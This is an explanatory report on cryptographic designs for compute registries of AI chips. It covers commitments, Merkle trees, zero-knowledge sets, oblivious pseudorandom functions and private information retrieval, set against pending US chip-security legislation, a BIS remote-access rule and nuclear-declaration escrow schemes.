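# Cryptographic methods for checking AI chip registries without exposing the records

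## What is a compute registry, and what must it be able to answer?

A compute registry is a record of advanced AI chips, their owners and their locations, kept for a regulator's use. The chips are data-centre processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. Each chip would have one entry listing its identifier (a serial number or built-in code unique to that chip), model, owner, location, and the date of its last sale or move. This list would also be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Cryptography offers several ways for a regulator to get specific answers from the records without holding a readable copy. Which of these methods would be useful depends on what the registry is for.

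*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists an international AI chip registry as one way to improve "visibility", the ability to track and assess who is developing and using advanced AI. Its case for governing AI through hardware rests on features that data and algorithms lack. Chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and regulators can count. A small number of firms also dominate several steps of chip production, which suggests that a registrar could collect most first entries from a few manufacturers. The co-authors disagree about which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, so it is better read as a list of options than as a recommendation.

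In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) address the different problem of how two rival governments could check that each is keeping to a treaty on AI. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training will let many sites work together as one. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either at the factory or through owners' declarations backed by inspections, and then monitor them with cameras or with location checks on the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access, whereas most of the more technical mechanisms they review need years of research. A plain list of chips needs no new technology, but a treaty registry lacks that access and a reason for each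 side to hand its list to the other.

Export control is the more immediate motive for a registry. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a user or place that its export licence or registration does not allow. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a recurring pattern in which buyers abroad acquire chips legally and the chips later turn up in China. A licensing office that knows only which chips were exported cannot detect this.

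### The law in December 2026

The nearest thing to a statutory registry is a power proposed in an American bill that had not become law as of early December 2026. Section 4(c) of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025, would let the Secretary of Commerce "maintain a record of covered integrated circuit products" that includes the location and current end-user of each. On 26 March 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 0 to advance its own version, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Representative Huizenga then proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. His text, dated 28 June and published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), repeats the record-keeping power almost word for word.

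Every version whose text is public uses the word "may", so Commerce could keep a record of chips and end users but would not have to. The two texts differ on who must supply the data. The Senate bill covers only firms that hold an export licence or similar authorisation, while the House amendment covers anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export of a chip going abroad. This difference matters a lot for a registry, because data from manufacturers would let the regulator compare their shipping lists with buyers' declarations.

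Under a closing clause of the House amendment, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. The power to demand data covers only chips that are in a foreign country or on their way to one. A registry built on this text would therefore omit the domestic data centres of American AI developers.

Neither text specifies how Commerce should store the record. The House Rules Committee amendment tells the Secretary to give priority to reducing "confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but this applies to future security mechanisms for the chips, not to the record-keeping power, which is in a separate paragraph. The amendment also requires Commerce to seek public feedback on possible guidance about how firms should share information securely, and to propose how the rules can apply in countries whose laws keep data within their borders. Those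 two tasks are the most obvious opportunities for a cryptographic design. The expected budget suggests a modest system. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates the cost of the House committee's version, allows for ten extra staff and $12 million over 2026–2031. It counts the work of writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but not of running a registry.

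Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released that package, but the record-keeping power has probably survived because the Senate and House texts both contain it. In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track the location of its processors for government audits. If the software works as announced, Nvidia will have something close to a live registry of its foreign customers' chips before any government does.

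The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, has acted under its existing powers. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule, effective 19 November 2026, aimed at companies that rent restricted chips through data centres in third countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are destined for a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of computing power, to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200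 chips. Computing power at linked sites is added together when applying the threshold.

Law firms' accounts of the BIS rule on remote GPU access describe records held by many private parties, with no central registry. Exporters must obtain and keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre does not supply enough information, that raises a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for recipients in those countries that are headquartered in the United States, if the exporter reports the transaction. Malaysia is moving towards its own list. Its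 trade minister said in November that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

No government is publicly known to have adopted or piloted a cryptographic compute registry, though one could have run a pilot without announcing it. Most of the evidence on how these methods perform comes from other fields, and how far it applies to chips has to be argued case by case.

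### Why a readable list is a target, and why locking the disk is not enough

Suppose a regulator's registry lists 10 million chips belonging to 200 owners, an average of 50,000 chips each. If each entry takes 200 bytes, the whole registry is two gigabytes, small enough for a thief to carry out on a memory stick.

A stolen registry would be useful to several kinds of attacker. A foreign intelligence service would learn which companies and agencies are building up capacity, how fast, and at which addresses, and a saboteur could use the same list. A competitor would see a rival's expansion before it was announced. A smuggler would learn which chips the regulator believes are in place and which it has already marked as missing. Chips stay in service for years, so a stolen copy would keep much of its value long after the theft. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial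 information among the main risks of governing compute, and recommend research into privacy-preserving technologies as one guardrail.

The obvious remedy is encryption, which scrambles readable data into a form that looks random. Reversing the scrambling requires a secret key, which is a long number. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The 200 owners could therefore send in encrypted entries without first agreeing on a secret key with the regulator.

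Most organisations use encryption to protect data "at rest", meaning on the disk. When an official logs in and types a chip's serial number, the server fetches the key, decrypts the relevant part of the database into its working memory, searches it, and displays the entry. This protects the records if someone steals the disk. But even when the encryption works as designed, an intruder who takes over the running server can read everything, because the server has the key and uses it all day. The encryption also doesn't stop a dishonest official, or an intruder who has stolen the password of an official with broad access.

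Moving the key into a separate tamper-resistant device helps less than one might expect. The intruder can no longer copy the key but can still ask the device to use it. At 1,000 decryptions a second, all 10 million entries would be readable in under three hours. Limits on the rate of requests would slow this down, and alarms might catch it, so the precaution is worth having. It does not alter the basic arrangement, in which a single organisation can read the whole list and whoever controls that organisation's systems can read it too. (A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to hide data even from the machine's operator, is a further variation, with costs and weaknesses of its own.)

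Even if no intruder gets in, owners may not want the regulator to read everything. In an international registry of the kind Sastry and colleagues list, the members would have to agree on which government holds the key, and it is hard to imagine a choice that both the United States and China would accept.

### Four queries

A regulator needs answers to particular questions and seldom has to read a whole inventory to get them. The illustrative registry has four such questions, each matched to a different method.

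| Query | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one serial number | A customs officer opens a server and asks whether a chip inside is on the list of missing chips | Private set membership: a test of whether one item is on a list, in which the list stays hidden and, in most designs, so does the item |
| Testing an owner's total against a limit | An owner with permission to hold 60,000 chips must show that it holds no more | A commitment, which is a short value that binds the owner to its records without revealing them, together with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about them is true and reveals nothing else |
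| Reconciling several parties' records | A manufacturer, a shipper and a cloud company look for chips that one of them sent and none of the others received | Private set intersection, which finds what two lists share, or secure multiparty computation, a joint calculation on private inputs that reveals only the agreed output |
| Opening a record under legal authority | A court orders the disclosure of one owner's entries in a smuggling case | Threshold encryption, in which a set number of key holders must act together to decrypt |

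The methods differ depending on who already knows the answer. An owner knows its own total and must convince a regulator that does not take its word for it. When several firms reconcile their records, nobody knows the answer at the start because it depends on their combined records. With a court order, somebody must eventually read the entry, so the design can only control who reads it, when, and with whose agreement.

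The November rule already raises questions of this kind. Its threshold applies to the total across linked data centres, so checking it means comparing a sum with a limit. An exporter that must find out whether a data centre has Chinese-owned customers is checking, roughly, whether any name on one list also appears on another, and at present it does so by requesting information about those customers. The rule fits these types of question only loosely, because ownership and control often take a lawyer to establish and no protocol can look up a fact that nobody has recorded. The rule also concerns who is currently renting the chips, which a list of chips and owners would not show.

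The threshold also determines how precise a registry would have to be. In a registry of 10 million chips, 750 is less than one in 13,000. A count accurate to one part in 10,000 could be off by 1,000 chips and so miss a cluster big enough to cross the threshold. Estimates from power bills or sales figures are not precise enough, so the methods have to work on individual chips.

### Hashes, proofs and dishonest parties

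Several of these methods depend on a hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character of the input produces an output with no visible relation to the original one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, or to recover an input from its output when there are too many possible inputs to try.

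The last condition matters for chips because serial numbers have a limited range of possible values. Suppose a regulator published only the hashes of missing chips' serial numbers, and each serial number had twelve digits. A single graphics card can calculate a billion hashes a second, so it could hash all trillion possible numbers in about 17 minutes and recover the entire list. Hashing alone hides serial numbers badly, although it works well for long random secrets, so a private check on a serial number also needs a secret key or added randomness.

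In a proof, the prover is the party that makes a claim, here usually a chip owner, and the verifier is the party that checks it, here usually the regulator. A sound proof system gives a lying prover almost no chance of convincing the verifier. A zero-knowledge system also protects the prover, because the verifier learns only that the claim is true. With such a system, the owner in the table could convince the regulator that it holds no more than 60,000 chips without disclosing whether it holds 59,000 or 12.

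The protection a protocol gives depends on how its designers expect the parties to behave. A semi-honest party follows every step correctly but keeps all the messages it receives and tries to learn more from them than it should. A malicious party may also break the protocol, for instance by sending malformed data, stopping once it has seen something useful, or changing its answers between rounds. Protocols that withstand malicious parties generally need more computation and communication, because each party must prove at each stage that it has followed the rules.

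The semi-honest assumption might suit established manufacturers that reconcile their shipping records under contract, with lawyers and auditors involved. It does not suit owners with something to hide, such as the smugglers an export-control registry exists to catch. The regulator is harder to classify, because officials may follow the procedure faithfully for years before an intruder takes over their server and deviates from it. A cautious design would treat the regulator as possibly malicious too, at least when protecting the secrecy of the records. Even security against malicious parties covers only what happens after the protocol begins. It does not detect an owner that leaves 5,000 chips off its list beforehand and then follows every step correctly.

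## How can an owner fix a declaration now and reveal it piece by piece later?

A commitment lets an owner fix all its records now and reveal individual ones later, and the regulator can tell whether any of them changed in between. The owner doesn't have to give the regulator a readable inventory of its chips on the first day. If the owner instead produced each record only when asked, it could alter the record to suit the question.

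*Mercurial Commitments with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Chase, Healy and colleagues, 2009) compares a commitment to a safe. The sender locks a value inside and hands the safe over. The recipient cannot see the value but knows it will not change, and the sender can supply the combination later. A commitment is *hiding* if the recipient learns nothing about the value before the sender opens it. It is *binding* if the sender cannot open it to any value except the original.

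An owner can build a commitment from a hash function H, such as SHA-256. The owner takes a record m, picks a random 256-bit number r, and publishes c = H(r, m). To open the commitment, the owner sends r and m to the regulator, who hashes them and compares the result with c. The commitment is binding because opening it to a different record would require two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find. The random number is needed to keep m hidden until the commitment is opened.

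### Why each record needs a random number

Without the random number, an attacker could recover the serial numbers by guessing, as with the hashed list of missing chips. An attacker who knows the manufacturer's numbering scheme may need to guess only the last ten digits, and at a billion guesses a second, trying all 10 billion combinations would take ten seconds. Including a 256-bit random number in the input creates far too many possibilities to try.

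A manufacturer and a buyer that each commit to the same chip will choose different random numbers and publish unrelated values, so the regulator cannot tell that both entries concern one chip. Diversion can show up as a mismatch between two parties' lists, but the regulator cannot detect that mismatch until somebody opens the entries.

### Ten million records under one hash

Publishing 10 million separate commitments would take 320 megabytes and would show how many chips there are. A Merkle tree reduces them to one 32-byte value. The commitments form the bottom row of the tree, its leaves. The builder hashes the first leaf together with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which halves the number of values. The builder then repeats this pairing on the results until one value remains. This value, called the root, changes if any record changes.

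A tree for 10 million chips needs 24 levels, because 23 levels give only 8.4 million places and 24 give 16.8 million. Dummy leaves fill the unused places. To prove that one record was in the declaration, the owner sends the record, its random number and the 24 hashes (768 bytes) beside its path to the root. The regulator computes the leaf, hashes it with its neighbour, hashes the result with the next neighbour, and after 24 steps compares the final hash with the published root. The 24 hashes reveal nothing about the other records, because each depends on random numbers that the regulator does not have.

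Nobody needs to see all 10 million records to build this tree. An owner with 50,000 chips can build its own 16-level tree and publish the root, and the regulator can join the 200 owners' roots with 8 more levels. The depth of an owner's tree reveals an upper limit on its chip count, since 16 levels have room for at most 65,536 chips. If every owner padded its tree to 20 levels with dummy records, the regulator could conclude only that each holds no more than about a million chips.

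### An escrow for nuclear sites

The most detailed plan for a declaration of this kind comes from arms control. American proposals had asked North Korea to declare the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons at the outset. If the talks then collapsed, the United States would be left with a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit cryptographically to the complete declaration at the start and reveal it site by site as the negotiations advance. The paper presents a design and reports no trial of it.

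Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. The grid has 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. They write each point's two coordinates in binary and join them into a string of 18 bits. Each bit selects one of two branches at a level of an 18-level Merkle tree, so every point leads to exactly one leaf. The leaf holds a commitment either to information about a site or to nothing. They expect 100 to 200 sites, so more than 99.8% of the points would be empty, but an outsider could not tell an empty leaf from a full one.

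Each full leaf has an outer message and an inner one. The outer message gives the facility's type, coordinates and status. It also includes a random number from North Korea and another from an outside party. The outside number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. The outer message ends with a hash of the inner message, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. North Korea could therefore admit that a storage site exists but keep its contents secret until just before an inspection.

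The process would begin with a freeze, in which North Korea would stop producing weapons material, commit to the inventory of every site and agree not to move anything between sites. Satellites could monitor for such movement. North Korea would then open one leaf at a time and admit inspectors, who would compare the declared inventory with what they found and could tag the items. The design allows the United States to pick sites at random, which would tell it more, or North Korea to start with sites that are already known, which it would probably prefer.

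Inspections of declared sites cannot show that the declaration is complete, so the design relies on challenges. If the United States suspects activity at another place, it sends the coordinates, and North Korea must prove what the corresponding leaf contains. If the leaf holds a site, the two sides schedule an inspection for later. If it is empty, North Korea must accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. Leaving out a site is therefore risky if the other side can find it independently. The number of challenges also needs a limit, because a government that could ask about all 151,200 points would learn the whole map. Neither Philippe and colleagues nor the cryptography itself sets that limit.

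Two additions to the scheme would be useful for chips. Rival governments may distrust each other's preferred hash functions, so the escrow can combine one from each side so that the result is secure if either function is. The declaring state can also sign a new commitment every period and include the hash of the previous one, which ties the state to its entire history of commitments. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already argued for committing years before any treaty exists, so that a state can later document where a given warhead has been. Similarly, a chip owner that starts publishing a monthly root in 2027 could prove in 2030 what it had recorded about a chip three years earlier, even if the law had not required any declaration at the time.

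### Proving that something is not on the list

Challenges work because every possible location has its own leaf. If the tree contained only the real sites, North Korea could prove that a site was present by opening its leaf, but it would have to open every leaf to prove that a location had no site.

A full tree is practical for maps. A one-minute grid over the entire globe has 233 million points and needs paths of 29 bits, and the leaf hashes would fill about 7.5 gigabytes. Serial numbers are harder, because twelve digits allow a trillion of them, which means 40 levels and 32 terabytes of leaf hashes for each owner. Longer numbers that mix letters and digits make a full tree infeasible. Giving all empty leaves the same value would let the owner compute an empty branch once and reuse it, but the repeated values would appear in the proofs and show which branches were empty. A regulator could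 use this to estimate how many chips the owner had.

*Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Micali, Rabin and Kilian, 2003) solved this problem. The owner builds only the branches that lead to real records and places a fake commitment at the top of each empty branch. The fake commitment looks like any other, but the owner can later open it to any value. When the regulator asks about a serial number in an empty branch, the owner builds the one missing path down to an empty leaf and opens the fake commitment to match it.

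The fakes use Pedersen's commitment scheme. All parties share a large prime p and two numbers g and h, derived from public randomness so that nobody knows the exponent x for which h = gˣ. A commitment to m is c = gᵐhʳ mod p, with r chosen at random. Someone who knew x could open c to a different value n by replacing r with r + (m − n)/x, which leaves the total exponent of g, m + xr, unchanged. The commitment is binding because nobody knows x.

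Micali and colleagues give each point in the tree its own number k to use in place of h. The owner sets k = hᵉ on the path to a real record and k = gᵉ at the top of an empty branch, where e is a random exponent it chooses. The owner can open a commitment to any value if it knows the exponent that links k to g. It knows this exponent at the top of an empty branch but not on a real path, so its commitments on real paths are binding. Both kinds of k look random to an outsider. To prove that a chip is on the list, the owner reveals e at every step of the path, and the regulator checks that k = hᵉ, which rules out commitments that the owner could open to anything. To prove that a chip is absent, the owner opens the path to an empty leaf without revealing e. It cannot do this for a declared chip, because the binding commitments along that chip's path fix the record at the end.

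A regulator that has received ten proofs of presence knows that the list has at least ten entries, but it cannot put any upper limit on the length. This scheme needs much more computation and larger proofs than a plain Merkle tree. With 256-bit security, committing takes up to 512 hashes and 512 modular exponentiations (raising a number to a large power modulo p) for each record. At an assumed rate of 10,000 exponentiations a second, one processor core would need about 43 minutes to commit to the records of 50,000 chips. A proof of presence carries seven values at each of 256 levels, or about 57 kilobytes even if each value takes only 32 bytes. Catalano, Fiore and Messina, in *Zero-Knowledge Sets with short proofs*, later worked on shortening these proofs.

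Chips often change hands, so an owner's set needs updating. In 2003, it was an open question whether a zero-knowledge set could be updated efficiently. Chase and colleagues mention a later proposal for updates. An owner that recommits once a month could also rebuild the whole set each time, which would take 43 minutes under the assumption above.

### Missile silos and data-centre traffic

Both sides take part in the escrow. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), considers what a state could prove on its own. In its example, a state promises to keep at most 100 missiles in 300 silos. The state publishes the locations of all 300, together with a hashed list of 200 that are empty. Every six months, a day before the demonstration, a public source of random numbers such as the University of Chile's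 picks two entries from the hashed list. The state reveals which silos these are, and another random bit decides which of the two it must show to be empty, either by leaving the cover open for commercial satellites or by streaming a video. A day is too short to choose a silo and remove its missile unnoticed. The report outlines a field experiment to test this, perhaps at one of the 50 American silos that hold no missile.

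The idea is sound, but the random numbers and hashes in the appendix's example are too short to be secure. Each entry consists of a silo's name and a ten-digit random number. With 300 known silo names, there are 3 trillion possible entries, so a machine that tries a billion a second would test them all in 50 minutes and recover the entire list. The appendix also cuts the hashes to eight characters. So many inputs match a hash that short that the state could wait for the draw and then, in most cases, open the chosen entry as any silo it liked. A real system would need long random numbers and complete hashes.

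The state draws two entries rather than one to discourage it from listing the same silo twice, but this is weak protection. A state that secretly keeps 150 missiles, and so has only 150 empty silos, could list 50 of them twice to make up the 200. The chance that a draw would include both copies of the same silo is about 0.25%, or about 5% over ten years of draws with a new list each time. The nuclear escrow prevents this by giving each location only one leaf. A chip registry should likewise use the serial number to determine a chip's place in the tree, so that an owner cannot hide a missing chip by listing another one twice.

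All these schemes commit an owner or a state to its own account of the facts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes a device that commits a data centre to the traffic that actually passes through its cables. The device sits on every link to the outside world and sends the auditor hashes of the traffic, while the operator stores the traffic itself. The auditor can later pick a hash, and the operator must then supply the matching data to a separate facility that reruns the computation. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the operator can check that it contains only hashes.

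An auditor might also be able to guess the data behind these hashes. A language model produces text in units called tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the auditor could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up the output. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten tokens in each message, or one hash for every hundred network frames. They estimate that storage for a year of traffic from 100,000 GPUs would cost about €22.5 million on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The device is still a concept that needs testing. It also can't find chips outside the monitored building, which would require a registry.

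### The escrow applied to data centres

An owner in the illustrative registry could use the nuclear design almost unchanged. The owner would use the 29-level tree that covers the whole globe, with one leaf for each map square. Data centres tend to cluster, so each leaf must have room for several sites. The outer message for each site would name the building and its operator. The inner message would give the number and models of its chips and the root of a second tree, which holds one record per chip. For a site with 50,000 chips, the exchanges would run as follows.

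| Step | What the owner sends | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | One root of 32 bytes | That the owner has fixed its records, but nothing about its sites or chips |
| Opening a site | The outer message and 29 hashes | That the owner declared a data centre at this place, and who operates it |
| Preparing an inspection | The inner message | How many chips of each model the owner says are there |
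| Checking a chip on site | One chip's record, its random number and 16 hashes | Whether the owner declared this chip at this site |
| Challenging another place | The contents of that leaf and 29 hashes | Whether the owner declared a data centre there |

The map matters less for chips than for warheads because the address of a large data centre is often public. The owner mainly needs to hide what the building contains, so most of the protection would come from the inner message. The regulator would learn a site's chip count before each inspection, but would learn the owner's total only after opening every site, unless the owner supplied a zero-knowledge proof about the sum.

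A challenge is also less useful to an export regulator than to a nuclear power. If the owner proves that it declared nothing at some address in Malaysia, the regulator has a statement that the owner cannot later change, but it still needs someone with the right to enter the building to check the site. A commitment cannot force an owner to cooperate, either. If the owner refuses to open a leaf, or claims to have lost the random number, the regulator has only a hash it cannot read, so the rules would have to treat a failure to open as a violation.

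Tracing a single chip is the most awkward case. A customs officer who finds a stray processor would have to ask each of the 200 owners about its serial number. Every owner, including the one that diverted the chip, would then know which chip the regulator had found.

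## How can one chip be checked against a list that stays hidden?

The customs officer could avoid alerting 200 owners if one organisation kept a combined list and answered questions about it. Suppose the regulator has a list of 20,000 missing chips from the illustrative registry of 10 million. The officer reads a serial number off a chip and wants to know whether the chip is on the list and, if not, where it is authorised to be. A buyer of second-hand processors might ask the same questions. In an ordinary lookup, the list holder would see which chip the officer had found. Giving officers a copy of the list would put all 20,000 entries on every customs laptop. Private set membership is designed to avoid both disclosures.

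How much a query needs to be hidden depends on who makes it. A regulator's own inspector may not need to hide queries from the regulator, although an intruder on the server would see them too. A buyer may want to hide a planned purchase, and an inspector from another government may want to hide which chips they have found.

The evidence comes mainly from browsers that check passwords against lists of stolen ones and from phones that look up unknown callers. Those lists can have billions of entries, so a chip registry is small by comparison.

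### Sending part of a hash

In the design that uses the fewest resources, the asker hashes the serial number and sends only the first few characters of the hash. The list holder returns every entry whose hash starts with those characters, and the asker looks for an exact match on its own machine. Have I Been Pwned, a public service that lists leaked passwords, works this way. Its clients send five hexadecimal characters, or 20 bits (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019, *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*). The service's list held 2.07 billion passwords when *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) used it as test data. With about a million possible prefixes, each reply would contain about 2,000 hashes.

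A prefix of two hexadecimal characters would divide a list of 20,000 missing chips into 256 parts of about 78 entries each. A reply would take 2.5 kilobytes. The list holder would learn that the chip was one of about 39,000 in the registry that share the prefix.

That group can shrink quickly. *Protocols for checking compromised credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal description of password-checking services. Thomas and colleagues cite its finding that a prefix cuts the number of guesses needed to identify a password, because some passwords are much more common than others. Serial numbers are unique, so they avoid this problem, but the list holder may know where the inspector is and use that to narrow the group. If the inspector is visiting an owner with 50,000 chips, only about 195 of them share a given prefix. An inspector who checks all eight chips in one server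 sends 64 bits in total, which would almost certainly identify the server if the registry records which chips it contains.

The design protects the list even less well. The asker receives 78 hashes made without random numbers, so it can recover the serial numbers within seconds by trying all 10 billion plausible ones. It can recover the whole list by requesting all 256 prefixes. Thomas and colleagues describe the same attack on password services. Have I Been Pwned accepts the risk, and even offers its collection for download, because criminals already have the passwords, but a regulator with a secret list could not accept it.

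### Looking up a chip with an OPRF

An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) lets one party scramble an item with another party's secret key, without the key holder seeing the item or the asker learning the key. A common version uses a group of prime order q, a set of values that can be multiplied together and in which any value raised to the power q gives 1. A public hash function H turns each serial number into a member of the group. The lookup has five steps.

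1. The list holder chooses a secret key b and replaces each serial number y on its list with H(y)ᵇ.
2. The asker, who has serial number x, chooses a random number a and sends H(x)ᵃ. This step is called blinding.
3. The list holder raises what it received to the power b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ.
4. The asker unblinds the reply by raising it to the power 1/a, the inverse of a modulo q. This cancels a and leaves H(x)ᵇ.
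5. The asker looks for H(x)ᵇ among the scrambled entries.

A toy example uses multiplication modulo 23 and a group of order 11. Let H(x) be 3, a be 4 and b be 5. The asker sends 3⁴, which is 12 modulo 23. The list holder returns 12⁵, which is 18. The inverse of 4 modulo 11 is 3, so the asker computes 18³ and gets 13, which equals 3⁵, the scrambled form of x. The asker gets this result without seeing b or showing H(x) to the list holder. Real systems use elliptic curves, where the keys are hundreds of bits long.

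The list holder learns only that somebody made a query, because any serial number could have produced H(x)ᵃ for some value of a. The asker learns the scrambled form of one serial number and whether that number is on the list. It cannot test further guesses on its own because it lacks b. Thomas and colleagues prove the security of their version for semi-honest parties. A malicious list holder could answer with a different key, which would make a listed chip appear unlisted. It could rule this out by attaching a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same key for the reply as for the list.

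Google's Password Checkup, which Thomas and colleagues describe, uses these equations on 3.36 billion pairs of usernames and passwords. Both sides first hash each pair with Argon2, which is deliberately slow and needs 256 megabytes of memory, to slow an attacker's guesses. The scrambled list is about 110 gigabytes, far too large to send to a browser, so Google splits it into 65,536 slices by the first two bytes of the hash. The browser sends the first two bytes of its own hash openly, along with its blinded value, and downloads the matching slice, which averages about 1.7 megabytes.

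The two bytes give Google some information. Thomas and colleagues estimate that 357,000 to 476,000 username and password pairs in use worldwide share each two-byte prefix. Hiding one more bit would nearly double both the running cost and the network delay.

Google released the system as a browser extension in February 2019, and nearly 670,000 people installed it within a month. It checked 21 million logins. The median check took 8.5 seconds, about half of it spent on the slow hash, and one in ten took more than 18 seconds. A thousand checks cost about $0.19, 94% of it for sending data. Wright and Mooney (2020) reported in *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* that Google was building the function into Chrome itself.

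A chip list is small enough that it would not need to be split into slices. At Google's 29 bytes per entry, a scrambled list of 20,000 missing chips takes 580 kilobytes and a list of all 10 million registered chips takes 290 megabytes, so a customs laptop could store the whole list. Each check would then need about 29 bytes in each direction and one exponentiation on the server, and the laptop would not have to send a prefix that the list holder could exploit.

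The drawback is that every laptop holds a copy of the list, and anyone with a copy could test serial numbers against it if b leaked. At 10,000 exponentiations a second, one processor core could test 10 billion serial numbers in under 12 days. The regulator can change keys by raising every entry to the power b′/b, where b′ is the new key, but this doesn't protect copies already taken off-site.

An OPRF can also reveal a chip's authorised location to an officer who has its serial number. The list holder encrypts each location with a key derived from the OPRF's output, H(y)ᵇ, so the officer can decrypt only that chip's entry. Thomas and colleagues propose something similar for extra information about a breach, but they derive the key from the hash of the username and password alone. Serial numbers are too easy to guess for a key derived only from their hash to be secure, so a registry should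 use the OPRF's output.

### Matching on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted values without decrypting them. In an example from Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor*, a server receives encryptions of 5 and 7 and produces an encryption of 12, but cannot read any of the three numbers.

Password Monitor, a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser, combines this with an OPRF. The browser obtains the scrambled form of a saved username and password, encrypts it under its own key and sends it to the server. The server runs a matching calculation against the list and returns an encrypted "true" or "false" that only the browser can decrypt. The OPRF is still needed to stop the browser from trying a dictionary of likely passwords offline.

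A simple matching calculation subtracts each list entry from the encrypted value, multiplies all the differences together, and multiplies the result by a random number. The final product is zero if the value equals any entry, and otherwise looks random. Multiplying encrypted numbers takes a lot of computation, and a list of 4 billion entries would need billions of multiplications. Microsoft Research uses a more refined calculation and splits the list into parts of about 60,000 entries, using two bytes of a hash of the username. The server therefore learns those two bytes. Microsoft still offers the feature on Windows and macOS.

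The list of 20,000 missing chips would be a third the size of one of Edge's parts, so a similar system could compare a serial number with the whole list, again without a prefix. The officer would receive a yes-or-no answer, and the regulator would not release a scrambled copy of the list. This seems the better choice if the regulator is worried about stolen laptops, although it requires more server computation than the plain OPRF lookup.

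### Fetching one record without revealing which

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets the officer fetch a whole record, such as a chip's authorised location, without the server learning which one. In Kim's example, a database has four records and the client wants the second. The client sends the numbers 0, 1, 0 and 0, each encrypted homomorphically. The server multiplies each record by the matching encrypted number and adds the results. The other three records contribute zero, so the client decrypts the sum to get the second record. Every encrypted number looks random, so the server cannot tell which one is the 1.

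The server has to process the entire database for each query, however small the record, because skipping a record would reveal that the client had not asked for it. *One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats how fast the server can read its memory as the limit on this kind of PIR. Some schemes avoid reading everything, but they need either separate preparation for each client or impractically large storage.

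Their scheme, SimplePIR, arranges the database as a square matrix D, so that the client sends one encrypted number per column instead of one per record. To fetch column j, the client takes a vector u that has a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, and sends

c = A·s + e + Δ·u

where A is a public random matrix, s is the client's secret key, e is a vector of small random errors, and Δ is a large constant. The errors make c look random to anyone without s. The server multiplies this by the database and returns

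D·c = (D·A)·s + D·e + Δ·(D·u)

The client subtracts (D·A)·s and rounds away the small term D·e, leaving D·u, which is column j. The product D·A does not depend on the query, so the server calculates it once and every client downloads it in advance as a "hint". The server then answers each query with less than one multiplication and one addition per byte of the database. Henzinger and colleagues measured 10 gigabytes a second on one processor core, while the fastest earlier single-server scheme reached about 0.26 on short records.

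For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chip is in the registry, the same team built a more compact structure that needs 8 bits per entry instead of about 128. A registry of 10 million chips would take up 10 megabytes instead of 160. The structure sometimes reports a match for an item that is not on the list, so customs would need a second check before accepting a chip as registered.

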